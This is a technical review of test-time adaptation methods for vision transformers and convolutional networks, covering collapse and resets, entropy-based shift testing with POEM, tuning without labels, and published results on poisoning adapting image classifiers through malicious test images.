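Keeping the weights close to the original does not guarantee a good model. On the hardest level of CCC, Lim and colleagues found that ROID averaged 14.3% accuracy on a ViT-B/16, slightly below the frozen model's 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. Scheduled resets raised the average to 25.7%. Some runs probably collapsed while their weights were still fairly close to the original, with the weight averaging too weak to bring them back.

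### Slow teachers and fixed teachers

CoTTA uses two copies of the model. One, the student, learns by gradient descent to match the predictions of the other, the teacher, which CoTTA can average over several altered views of an image. The teacher follows the student slowly:

θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

With the usual β = 0.999, one bad update to the student barely affects the teacher. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step. It therefore resets a given weight about once every 1,000 updates, as often as RDumb does, but never resets all the weights together. CoTTA works less well than RDumb, possibly because each restored weight rejoins a network that has otherwise drifted.

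Slow averaging postpones the trouble. Sójka and colleagues write out the teacher after n updates:

θ_teacher = β^n θ_0 + (1 − β) Σ_i β^(n−i) θ_student,i

After n updates, the original weights make up a fraction β^n of the teacher. With β = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and their errors carry over to the next student.

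Updating the teacher very slowly delays the decline in performance but does not prevent it. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA did better than with a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of the ImageNet-C sequence, but far worse over 100. If each repetition has the usual 75,000 images in batches of 64, the original weights still make up about a tenth of the slow teacher after 20 repetitions, but less than 0.001% after 100.

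Sójka and colleagues therefore set β to 1, so the teacher never changes. It still makes mistakes on corrupted images, but they do not get worse. The student can improve on the teacher because the two receive different versions of the same image, and training the student to match the teacher's predictions across these versions teaches it to ignore some of the corruption.

Fixing the teacher also weakens the model's response to new conditions. On a ResNet-50 with batches of 64, fixing CoTTA's teacher raised accuracy on CCC from 8.3% to 26.3%, but lowered it from 52.8% to 35.4% over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C. The moving teacher kept average accuracy high in the ImageNet-C test, but the share of images that the frozen model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong rose with each repetition. With a fixed teacher, that share stayed constant.

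The gain on CCC also owes much to batch norm. Simply replacing the ResNet's stored statistics with those of each batch gave 27.3%, slightly more than any of the four established methods that Sójka and colleagues fitted with a fixed teacher. A vision transformer has no such statistics, and its results are less striking. On a ViT-B/16 over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, fixing the teacher helped two of the four methods and hurt the other two:

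| Method | Moving teacher | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| CoTTA | 41.7% | 40.7% |
| RoTTA | 40.6% | 42.9% |
| PETAL | 42.8% | 41.1% |

The frozen model scored 39.8%, so even the best combination gained less than four points, even though Sójka and colleagues used labels to choose the learning rates. RDumb gained 15 points on CIN-C, which contains the same corruptions at the same severity, suggesting that a ViT-B/16 can adapt much more. The streams are not identical, so the comparison is only approximate.

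### Stored states for recurring conditions

Weather and lighting conditions recur, so a model could keep what it learned in fog and reuse it when fog returns. *ReservoirTTA* describes a system with several specialised models. It groups incoming images by features that reflect their style, starts a new model when an unfamiliar group appears, and sends each image to the model for its group. Foggy images then update the fog model without changing the noise model.

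This reduces interference between conditions but does not remove the errors that each specialist accumulates. Lim and colleagues added ReservoirTTA to ETA on a ResNet-50. The combination reached 42.0% accuracy at medium difficulty on CCC, compared with 39.4% for scheduled resets, but only 1.2% at the hardest level, where resets reached 9.8%. Splitting the stream among several models gives each one fewer bad updates, but a model that specializes in severe corruption still learns from mostly wrong predictions.

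The retrieval version of IMSE, from Baek and colleagues, stores settings for a single vision transformer. The singular values that IMSE adapts are few enough to save for every condition, at about 0.33 megabytes each time. The method works as follows:

1. For each batch, it computes the mean and variance of the patch tokens before they enter the first block. These describe how the images look, and adaptation does not change them.
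2. It compares these values with a running average for the current condition, using a symmetric form of the KL divergence.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it saves the current singular values with their description.
4. It loads the saved set whose description is closest to the new images and continues adapting from there.

On a continual stream with 5,000 images per corruption, a ViT-Base reached 64.4% with the stored settings and 62.2% without them, compared with 50.1% for the frozen model. Each corruption appeared only once, so the benefit of the stored settings must have come from similar corruptions, such as shot noise after Gaussian noise.

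Detecting every change turned out to be unnecessary. In a test where severity gradually rose and fell, Baek and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04. The F1 score for detecting changes, which accounts for both missed changes and false alarms, dropped from 0.77 to 0.28, but accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.6%. Fewer detections also mean fewer stored sets.

Stored settings shorten recovery, but they can bring back old mistakes. If the model had begun to favour one class in fog, it will start with that bias when the fog returns. Baek and colleagues tested their method on a continual stream of only 75,000 images, a hundredth of a CCC run, and did not compare it with scheduled resets, so it is unclear how the method would behave over months of use.

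### Comparing the remedies with a scheduled reset

Lim and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for vision transformers, using a ViT-B/16 on the full CCC benchmark. Ranked entropy minimization, from Han and colleagues, compares each image with partly hidden versions of itself. C-MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the image. RDumb is ETA with scheduled resets.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
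|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% | 26.7% |
| ETA, scheduled resets | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% | 44.6% |
| ETA, ASR | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% | 45.6% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% | 42.5% |
| ROID, scheduled resets | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% | 46.0% |
| ROID, ASR | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% | 47.7% |
| C-MAE | 51.2% | 43.5% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
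| Ranked entropy minimization | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |

Ranked entropy minimization beats every method with resets on the two easier levels, by more than four points. On the hardest level it falls below the frozen model, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between runs. C-MAE does well on the hardest level but worse than the frozen model on the easiest. No method without resets in this table beats RDumb at every level. Ranked entropy minimization looks like the better choice for an operator who knows that the images will stay fairly legible, but few operators can be sure of that.

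ASR does beat scheduled resets at every level, but it is itself a way of resetting. Its average lead on the transformer is 1.0 point with ETA and 1.7 with ROID. On a ResNet-50 the lead is larger, as these averages over the three levels show:

| ResNet-50 | Alone | Scheduled resets | ReservoirTTA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9% | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.7% |
| EATA | 29.8% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
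| ROID | 34.3% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small held-out part of CCC's hardest level, which may have improved its results at that level. *RDumb++* (2026), another method that times its resets, was tested only on a ResNet-50 at medium difficulty, with a million images per stream, so it adds little evidence about transformers.

Scheduled resets do not protect every transformer. Press and colleagues found that, at the hardest level, a Swin transformer (which computes attention within small windows) reached 8.0% accuracy with RDumb, compared with 9.3% when frozen. The reset comes too late if a model starts to fail within the first thousand updates.

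Updating after every image makes it harder for these safeguards to work. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a ViT-B/16 this way on 5,000 images of each ImageNet-C corruption, without planned breaks between corruptions. Its method, SEGA, erases increasingly large parts of each image and measures how much the prediction entropy changes. SEGA restores the original weights when the running average of this change exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

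| Method, one image per update | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.8% |
| SAR | 46.1% |
| SAR with ReservoirTTA | 42.5% |
| RDumb | 40.8% |
| SEGA | 37.1% |

RDumb again beats the more elaborate ReservoirTTA. SAR resets the model only when entropy is very low, and its error still reached 99.6% on contrast. SEGA's advantage over RDumb comes from more than the timing of its resets, because SEGA also trains the model to give consistent predictions on the erased copies. But SEGA still needs its reset rule. Without that rule and a second one that skips some images, its error was 62.2%, worse than the frozen model's. Adding back only the reset rule lowered the error to 37.7%. SEGA took about 2.6 times as long to run as RDumb, and at each reset it also discards everything the model has learned from adapting, as RDumb does.

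## Adapting when the shift has been misjudged

Most adaptation methods do not check whether the images have changed before updating the model. They therefore treat clean photographs, sketches and medical images from an unusual mix of patients much like images corrupted by fog. These cases need different responses, and sometimes the model should not be updated at all.

### Clean images and mild corruption

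Adapting a vision transformer on clean images has little benefit, but it may not do much harm either. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) tested several adaptation methods on clean ImageNet photographs, updating the model after every image. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, given here in percentage points.

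| Method | ViT, accuracy | ViT, calibration error | ResNet-50 with group norm, accuracy | ResNet-50 with group norm, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 84.52% | 0.99 | 79.95% | 2.43 |
| Tent | 84.42% | 1.35 | 79.63% | 8.94 |
| EATA | 84.57% | 1.41 | 79.91% | 7.09 |
| SAR | 84.52% | 1.01 | 79.97% | 2.50 |
| CoTTA | 84.47% | 2.09 | 79.87% | 3.41 |

Tent hardly changed the ResNet's accuracy but more than tripled its calibration error. This matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which images a person should check.

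Entropy minimization can do far worse without any shift if the classes overlap. Bar and colleagues show this with two equally common classes and a single feature x, normally distributed around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary, x = 0, classifies 84% of points correctly. On new data from the same distribution, entropy minimization pushed the boundary so far out that the classifier gave every point the same class.

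The cluster assumption fails in this example because the centres of the two bell curves are exactly two standard deviations apart, and the combined density dips between such curves only when the distance is greater. The boundary therefore starts where the data are densest, and moving it in either direction lowers the average entropy. The ViT's classes are much better separated on clean photographs, which probably explains why its accuracy barely changed.

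In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tried to find how severe a corruption must be before adaptation helps. They ran Tent separately on the 10,000 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Their model was a wide residual network with batch norm, so they also tested new batch statistics without any entropy step.

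| Severity | Frozen model | New batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average but lowered it in six of the 75 conditions. These were brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1, where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at the mildest brightness level, whereas it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0% on the most severe impulse noise.

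Batch statistics alone produced 12.2 of the 13.3 points gained on average, and 0.8 of the 1.1 points lost on mild brightness. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Tent would harm a vision transformer, which usually has no batch statistics.

In the same study, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of replacing the batch statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's reliability filter, but its redundancy filter is a more likely cause. That filter skips an image when the cosine similarity between its class probabilities and the running average of earlier ones exceeds 0.05. If a prediction is certain and the average is spread evenly over K classes, the similarity is 1/√K. The threshold works on ImageNet, where a thousand classes give a similarity of 0.03 and the image passes. On CIFAR-10, ten classes give 0.32, so EATA skips nearly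 every image and does little beyond replacing the statistics.

### Shifts other than corruption

Adapting the normalization layers works much better for corruption than for other kinds of shift. Huang and colleagues compared three groups of tests on CLIP ViT-B/16: natural shifts, which include sketches, artworks and difficult photographs of ImageNet classes; fine-grained classification, such as distinguishing aircraft models or flower species; and the corrupted images of ImageNet-C.

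| Method | What it adapts | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | normalization layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| SAR | normalization layers | 57.5% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | normalization layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| TPS | text vector of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | estimated class frequencies | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
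| R-TPT | text prompt | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% |

DeYO gained 9.5 points on corruptions and only 0.7 on natural shifts. TPS, which adjusts the vector that represents each class, shows the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each shift disturbs. Noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalization layers control, whereas with a sketch of a dog or an unfamiliar aircraft, the problem is matching the image to the right class description.

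In most rows, choosing the wrong method only misses a possible gain. But R-TPT, which helped on natural shifts, reduced accuracy on corruptions from 25.5% to 4.5%. Tent has also caused net harm on shifts other than corruption, such as when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports harm even on CIFAR10.1, a set of newly collected photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10.

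With medical scans, accuracy may also drop for reasons unrelated to how the images look. In *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?*, Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues (2026) studied CT-CLIP, a relative of CLIP with a three-dimensional vision transformer. Because one scan can show several abnormalities, CT-CLIP decides on each of 18 abnormalities separately, comparing the scan with one sentence that says the abnormality is present and another that says it is absent.

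Tent lowered CT-CLIP's accuracy from 63.3% to 60.5% on scans of new patients from the collection it was trained on. The model already reported too many abnormalities, with only 29.6% of its positive findings correct, and Tent made it report more. It found slightly more of the true abnormalities (71.2%, up from 69.8%), but the share of its positive findings that were correct fell to 28.3%.

Mahdizadeh and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a scan with an abnormality scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was almost the same with Tent (0.712) as without it (0.713). The update moved scores across the decision threshold without ranking the scans any better.

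Two other comparisons in the study suggest checking the inputs and the model before adapting:

- Cutting each scan from 240 slices to 40 reduced CT-CLIP's AUROC from 0.713 to 0.588. Tent brought it back only to 0.591, whereas restoring the slices would recover the whole loss.
- On RAD-ChestCT, an external collection, CT-CLIP scored 0.499, no better than chance. The best adaptation method raised this to 0.533, while a different model, fVLM, scored 0.612 without adapting at all.

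The best method is CARVE, which Mahdizadeh and colleagues designed for scans with several findings. It estimates how many abnormalities a scan shows, then raises the probabilities of that many findings and lowers the rest. They report gains throughout, but on fVLM, CARVE improved all six measures on both collections by almost exactly 5% of their original values. Measures as different as AUROC and precision rarely improve by such similar proportions, so these gains need replication before anyone relies on them.

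### Changed class frequencies and unknown classes

The mix of classes in a stream can also change while the images look the same. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* isolated this case by changing only the class frequencies in CIFAR-10. The frozen network had an error of 7.8%, which Tent with batch norm raised to about 76%.

Batch norm makes it easy to mistake a change in class frequency for a change in appearance. Suppose a feature has the value 3 for ships and 0 for everything else. If 10% of a batch are ships, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so a ship's standardized value is (3 − 0.3)/0.9 = 3. If 90% are ships, the mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation is still 0.9, so the value drops to 0.33. Normalization has removed most of the evidence for ships only because the batch contains more of them.

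When classes arrive in clusters, a model with layer norm is affected only through the loss, including any assumption in it that the classes are balanced. Huang and colleagues found that most methods for CLIP ViT-B/16 stayed close to the frozen model's accuracy on clustered classes, and did somewhat worse as the clustering became stronger. MOON, which classifies the images of a batch jointly and models their mix of classes, benefited from the clustering and reached 71.0% accuracy when the classes arrived one after another.

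Images from unknown classes are harder to handle, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose the dog, cat and fox classifier is given an image of a wolf and assigns the three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient with respect to the logits is the same as for an unclear image of a dog with those probabilities, so the update raises the logit for "dog". This cannot make the prediction correct, and through the shared parameters it may also raise the probability of "dog" for foxes that resemble wolves.

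An entropy filter catches only some of these images. The limit of 0.4 ln K is 0.44 for three classes, so it would exclude the wolf above, whose prediction has an entropy of 0.90. If the classifier gave "dog" 0.95, "cat" 0.04 and "fox" 0.01, the entropy would be 0.22 and the wolf would pass. If many wolves appeared in a row, a loss that spreads predictions across the classes could add a different error by reassigning some of them to "cat" and "fox". Tests on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C cannot detect these errors, because every image in those datasets belongs to a class the model knows.

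### Choosing a learning rate without labels

Even when the method suits the shift, adaptation can fail because the learning rate is wrong. Researchers can try several rates and keep the one with the best test accuracy, but this requires labels that a deployed model lacks. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025), for example, tries four learning rates and selects the one with the lowest mean error. For Tent on ImageNet-C, the best rate was 0.001 for a model pretrained with DINO and 0.000001 for one pretrained with MoCo. These were the highest and lowest rates tried, so the true optima may be more than a thousandfold apart.

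In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared rules for choosing a method's settings when labels are unavailable. They ran each method with at least eight combinations of settings, such as learning rate and momentum. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen settings on CIFAR-100-C for ResNeXt-29, a convolutional network that scored 53.6% without adaptation.

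| Rule for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on all test labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 59.2% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| Best accuracy on original, clean data after adapting | 59.9% | 61.8% | 59.5% |
| Best settings on ImageNet-C | 59.6% | 61.9% | 45.7% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 59.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
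| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 11.7% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy works very badly for these methods. They already minimize entropy, so that run has likely collapsed. More generally, Cygert and colleagues found that a method's own objective is a poor basis for choosing its settings. The consistency rule did poorly for SAR here but fairly well for entropy methods overall, though such pairings of method and rule failed on harder streams.

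The choice of rule also changes which method looks best. Across five datasets, EATA ranked second when Cygert and colleagues tuned with all the labels, but Tent beat it under four of the five other rules they compared. MEMO, which resets after every image, was the only method robust to the choice. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 59.3% and 61.3% under every rule.

Using a hundred labelled images gave close to the best result for all three methods in the table. Cygert and colleagues conclude that only rules with some supervision, from a few test labels or from the original data, work consistently. However, *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* found that tuning can fail even with the test labels, because each update changes the model used on later batches.

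Recent papers on vision transformers differ on how sensitive adaptation is to the learning rate. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested a method called SPA at its official learning rate of 0.01. A ViT-B collapsed in 8 of the 15 combinations of corruption and random seed tested, and the accuracy of a smaller ViT-S fell to near chance after 1,280 images. The largest rate that avoided collapse in every test was 0.0005, one-twentieth of the official rate. By contrast, *Ramen* (2026), which adapts CLIP-type models on stored images similar to the current one, reports that its best learning rate stayed much the same across datasets and sizes of vision transformer.

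Prompt tuning also seems to tolerate a poorly chosen learning rate better. Huang and colleagues found gaps of 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS between the best and worst rates they tried, without the severe collapse common in other methods.

An alternative is to reuse settings tuned on a benchmark, but this can reduce accuracy. Sójka and colleagues tuned learning rates on a long ImageNet-C stream and applied them to other datasets. The tuned rates helped AdaContrast and RoTTA, but CoTTA did better at its default rate. Bar and colleagues tuned CoTTA's learning rate on a stream whose corruption changed every 1,000 images, then used the same rate on one corruption at a time. A ViT's accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 31.9% to 17.3%. They attribute CoTTA's poor results in that test to the learning rate.

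*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) notes that entropy and consistency vary so much between medical centres that settings chosen using these measures perform unreliably.

### Using entropy to test for a shift

Bar and colleagues designed their method, POEM (protected online entropy matching), to leave the model alone when there is no distribution shift. While Tent always updates the model to lower entropy, POEM updates it so that the entropies of new images follow the same distribution as those of clean ones.

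Before deployment, the frozen model classifies a set of clean images, which need no labels, and POEM records the entropy of each prediction. For a new image with entropy Z, it then computes

u = F(Z)

where F(Z) is the share of clean images with an entropy of Z or less. An image with u = 0.7 has a higher entropy than about 70% of the clean ones. If the new images come from the same distribution as the clean ones, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its average is 0.5.

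POEM tests this by betting imaginary money. It starts with S = 1, and each image multiplies the total:

S_new = S_old × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The bet ε lies between −2 and 2, and POEM has to set it before processing the image. A positive ε is a bet that u will exceed 0.5. After each image, a gradient step moves ε towards values that would have won more.

Without a shift, u − 0.5 averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Suppose ε = 1 and two clean images have u = 0.7 and u = 0.3. The total becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a small loss. If fog raised u to 0.7 for every image, the total would grow by 20% each time and pass 100 after 26 images.

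A large total is therefore evidence of a shift. By Ville's inequality, if there is no shift, the probability that S ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at S = 100 thus has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the stream runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every image would not give this protection.

### From the bet to the update

POEM also uses the bet to decide how far to move each prediction's entropy. The factor 1 + ε(u − 0.5) acts as an estimate of how common each value of u has become. Adding it up from 0 to u gives the estimated share of recent images with a lower entropy:

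Q(u) = u − (ε/2) u(1 − u)

With ε = 1, an image at u = 0.7 gets Q = 0.595. It is at the 70th percentile among clean images but only at about the 60th among recent ones. Its target entropy Z̃ is therefore the 59.5th percentile of the clean entropies. The basic loss is

L = ½ (Z − Z̃)²

With the target held fixed, the gradient is (Z − Z̃)∇Z, which is Tent's gradient multiplied by the difference between the current entropy Z and the target Z̃. If Z is 0.50 and the target is 0.35, the update is 0.15 times as large as Tent's. If ε is zero, then Q(u) = u, so the target equals the current entropy and the model isn't updated. If the model has become too confident, ε turns negative and the updates raise entropy, whereas Tent is designed only to lower it.

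This correction has to come before the model fully collapses. At u = 0, Q(u) is also 0 whatever the bet, so a fully collapsed model already meets its target, and the entropy gradient is close to zero.

POEM observes the first 100 images without changing the model. It then updates the model after each later image, without waiting for an alarm, by an amount that depends on ε. The guarantee from Ville's inequality therefore covers only false alarms. The claim that updates do no harm depends on ε staying near zero and on experimental results.

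Those experiments are encouraging for vision transformers. On clean ImageNet, POEM's accuracy was 84.48%, compared with 84.52% for the frozen ViT, and the calibration error stayed at 0.98 points. The squared distance that the parameters moved was 0.32, compared with 4.35 for Tent and 6.70 for EATA. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image per update, POEM was also the most accurate:

| Method | ViT | ResNet-50 with group norm |
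|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

POEM's lead also depends on two additions to entropy matching. The version in the table skips images with an entropy above 2.76, EATA's limit, and gives more weight to images with confident predictions. Without these additions, POEM reached 60.6% on the ViT, below Tent. The weight is exp(2(2.76 − Z)), which can exceed 200 for a very confident prediction, so some of the improvement may come from larger steps.

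POEM beat the frozen model on all 15 corruptions with the ViT, but with the ResNet it did worse than the frozen model on four, including snow, where accuracy dropped from 40.3% to 21.6%.

### Missed shifts and needless updates

An entropy test cannot detect errors that leave confidence unchanged. If snow makes a model classify dogs as wolves with its usual confidence, the values of u look normal and give POEM no signal to adapt. POEM's bet also responds only to the average of u. Suppose a new camera makes half the images clearer and half less clear, so that u is 0.2 for one half and 0.8 for the other. The average is still 0.5, so a steady bet in either direction gains nothing, even though the distribution has changed.

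The test can also react to changes that call for no adaptation. Suppose u averages 0.4 for an easy class and 0.6 for a hard one. If the two are equally common, the overall average is 0.5. If the hard class rises to 90% of the stream, the average becomes 0.58, and POEM starts to lower entropies even though the images in each class look the same as before. Bar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest reweighting the clean reference to match the new class frequencies. This requires first estimating those frequencies without labels.

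Unknown classes cause a similar false response. If 30% of the images belong to unknown classes and have u = 0.95, while the rest average 0.5, the overall average is 0.635. POEM's entropy limit may keep the unknown images out of the parameter updates, but POEM still uses them to update the bet. It then lowers the entropy targets for the known images, which makes the model overconfident about classes it already handled well.

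The clean reference has to match the deployed system closely. Bar and colleagues built on existing code but replaced its image preprocessing with the steps used in training the ViT, so that the reference entropies would be correct. A preprocessing mismatch, like the missing CT slices, would show up in the test as a change in the outside world.

Adaptation may not help even when the alarm is correct, because with enough images a good test detects shifts too small to be worth correcting. On a ResNet-50 without adaptation, the betting total grew to as much as 10^200 on images with the mildest brightness change, which is overwhelming evidence of a shift. Yet in tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, mild brightness was one of the few conditions where Tent did harm.

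Mahdizadeh and colleagues tried a simpler gate that lets the model adapt to a CT scan only if its probabilities for the different abnormalities vary enough. On two of three datasets, this variation was close to random at separating scans the model classified well from those it did not, and on the third it was modestly useful. They therefore recommend the gate only for skipping scans on which the predictions are nearly all alike, not for finding scans that adaptation would improve.

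## Malicious images in the test stream

An adapting model learns from every user's images, so one user's input can change the answers that others receive. An attacker can also alter an image so that a frozen model misclassifies it, but this does not affect the results for other users' images, because a frozen model classifies each image separately.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that very few malicious images can change a model's predictions for other images in the same batch. On ImageNet-C, when 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, more than 92% of attacks made the model give someone else's unaltered image a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attacker had unusual access because they knew the model's current weights and could see the other images in the batch.

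### Shared statistics and lasting updates

With batch norm, a malicious image can immediately change how the model processes other people's images in the same batch. Suppose a batch has nine ordinary images, and a feature has the value 1 in three of them, 2 in another three and 3 in the rest. A malicious tenth image with the value 52 raises the mean from 2 to 7. The standardized value for an image with the value 3 then falls from 1.22 to −0.27, which moves it from above average to below average. In general, if m of n values exceed the ordinary average by L, the mean rises by (m/n)L, and L has no upper limit. If the model computes new statistics for each batch, the effect ends with that batch.

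The second route is the weight update. Malicious images contribute to the gradient, and the resulting γ and β apply to every later image until something corrects them.

A vision transformer with layer norm lacks the first route because it normalizes each token separately. Tent also makes each batch's predictions before updating the model, so malicious images can change predictions in later batches but not in their own. The update uses the average of the images' gradients, so one image with a very large gradient can dominate it, as the value 52 dominated the mean.

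Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on a model without batch norm has to work through the weight update. In most of their experiments, they designed the malicious images without simulating that update, so the attacks' high success rates mainly reflect the batch norm statistics that images in a batch share. They also note that adapting to each image separately, as MEMO does, avoids the risk.

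The four other studies described below tested their attacks on convolutional networks, so the risk to vision transformers is largely inferred from how their updates work.

### Damage from a small number of images

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can submit images but cannot see the model's weights or answers. Ten malicious images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 photographs from 76.20% to 41.83%. The model was adapted with DUA, which gradually updates the batch-norm statistics and has no entropy loss. A layer-norm transformer could not fail in this way because it has no batch-norm statistics. The paper's introduction attributes the drop to test-time training, but its results section and the starting accuracy both indicate that the method was DUA.

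Tent was harder to damage. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost 12.5 points of accuracy on fog and 15.2 on low contrast after receiving 40 batches of 200 malicious images. When each batch had only a 20% chance of being malicious, it lost 4.9 points on fog and 11.6 on low contrast.

The results for test-time training are more relevant to transformers because Cong and colleagues used networks with group norm for that method. Group norm shares no statistics between images, so the damage must have come from weight updates. On images with severe glass blur, a ResNet-18 scored 61.9% when frozen, but 30.9% after adapting to 50 malicious images and 27.0% after 100. However, test-time training changes all the weights of the feature extractor, and Cong and colleagues say this made it easier to attack than methods that change only normalization layers. A transformer with Tent has fewer parameters for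 an attacker to influence.

Adapting to ordinary images beforehand gave little protection against malicious ones. Test-time training on 5,000 ordinary images raised accuracy on glass blur by 8.5 points, but 100 malicious images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

Ordinary images that arrived after the attack repaired the model. With DUA, accuracy on glass blur was 66.2% when 500 ordinary images followed 500 malicious ones, and 44.4% when the malicious ones came last. Cong and colleagues found similar recoveries with the other methods, including Tent. Recovery might be much harder after prediction collapse, when the entropy gradient is close to zero.

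### The dispute over realistic assumptions

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. An online service continually changes its model's weights and keeps them on its own servers, so an attacker would not normally know them. The attacker also would not see other users' images or be able to submit every malicious image before anyone else used the service.

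| Study | Knows the current weights | Sees other users' images | Malicious images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | yes | yes | during adaptation |
| Cong and colleagues | no | no | before adaptation |
| Su and colleagues | no | no | during adaptation |

The second row is a little unfair, because Cong and colleagues also mixed malicious and ordinary inputs.

Su and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's original weights, which is reasonable for a service built on a public checkpoint, as many vision transformers are. They adapted earlier attacks to these limits and added two stronger ones. The table gives error rates on ordinary users' images when half of the stream is malicious. "Attacked" refers to the most harmful attack they tried against each method. They tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

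| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

These results support the claim that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. Tent on CIFAR-10-C is the only case of net harm in the table, and CoTTA and ROID lose little there. SAR's error on ImageNet-C rose by less than two points under the adapted version of the attack by Wu and colleagues.

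The comparison with the frozen model may understate the risk to transformers. Recomputing batch statistics on the test images, without updating any weights, greatly improves a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C, so it can take some bad weight updates before it does worse than the frozen model. A vision transformer does not get this benefit, so bad updates could make it worse than the frozen model sooner.

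Su and colleagues also make some generous assumptions of their own. Few attackers could supply half of a busy service's images, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. They tested smaller shares on CIFAR-10-C:

| Share of stream that is malicious | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 45.2% | 26.8% |

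At a 10% share, the attack nearly doubled Tent's error but raised SAR's by only about one point.

Su and colleagues describe placing malicious batches between ordinary ones. If the batches are fully separate, the malicious images cannot affect the batch statistics of ordinary users, so Tent's performance losses must come from lasting weight updates. Such updates can also damage a layer-norm transformer, although the effect could be much larger or smaller.

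### Targeted errors that averages can hide

An attacker may gain more from causing a few chosen errors than from ruining the whole model. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attack that targets only images with a particular visual mark, such as a patch. The attacker wants the model to give all of these images the same wrong label and classify other images much as usual.

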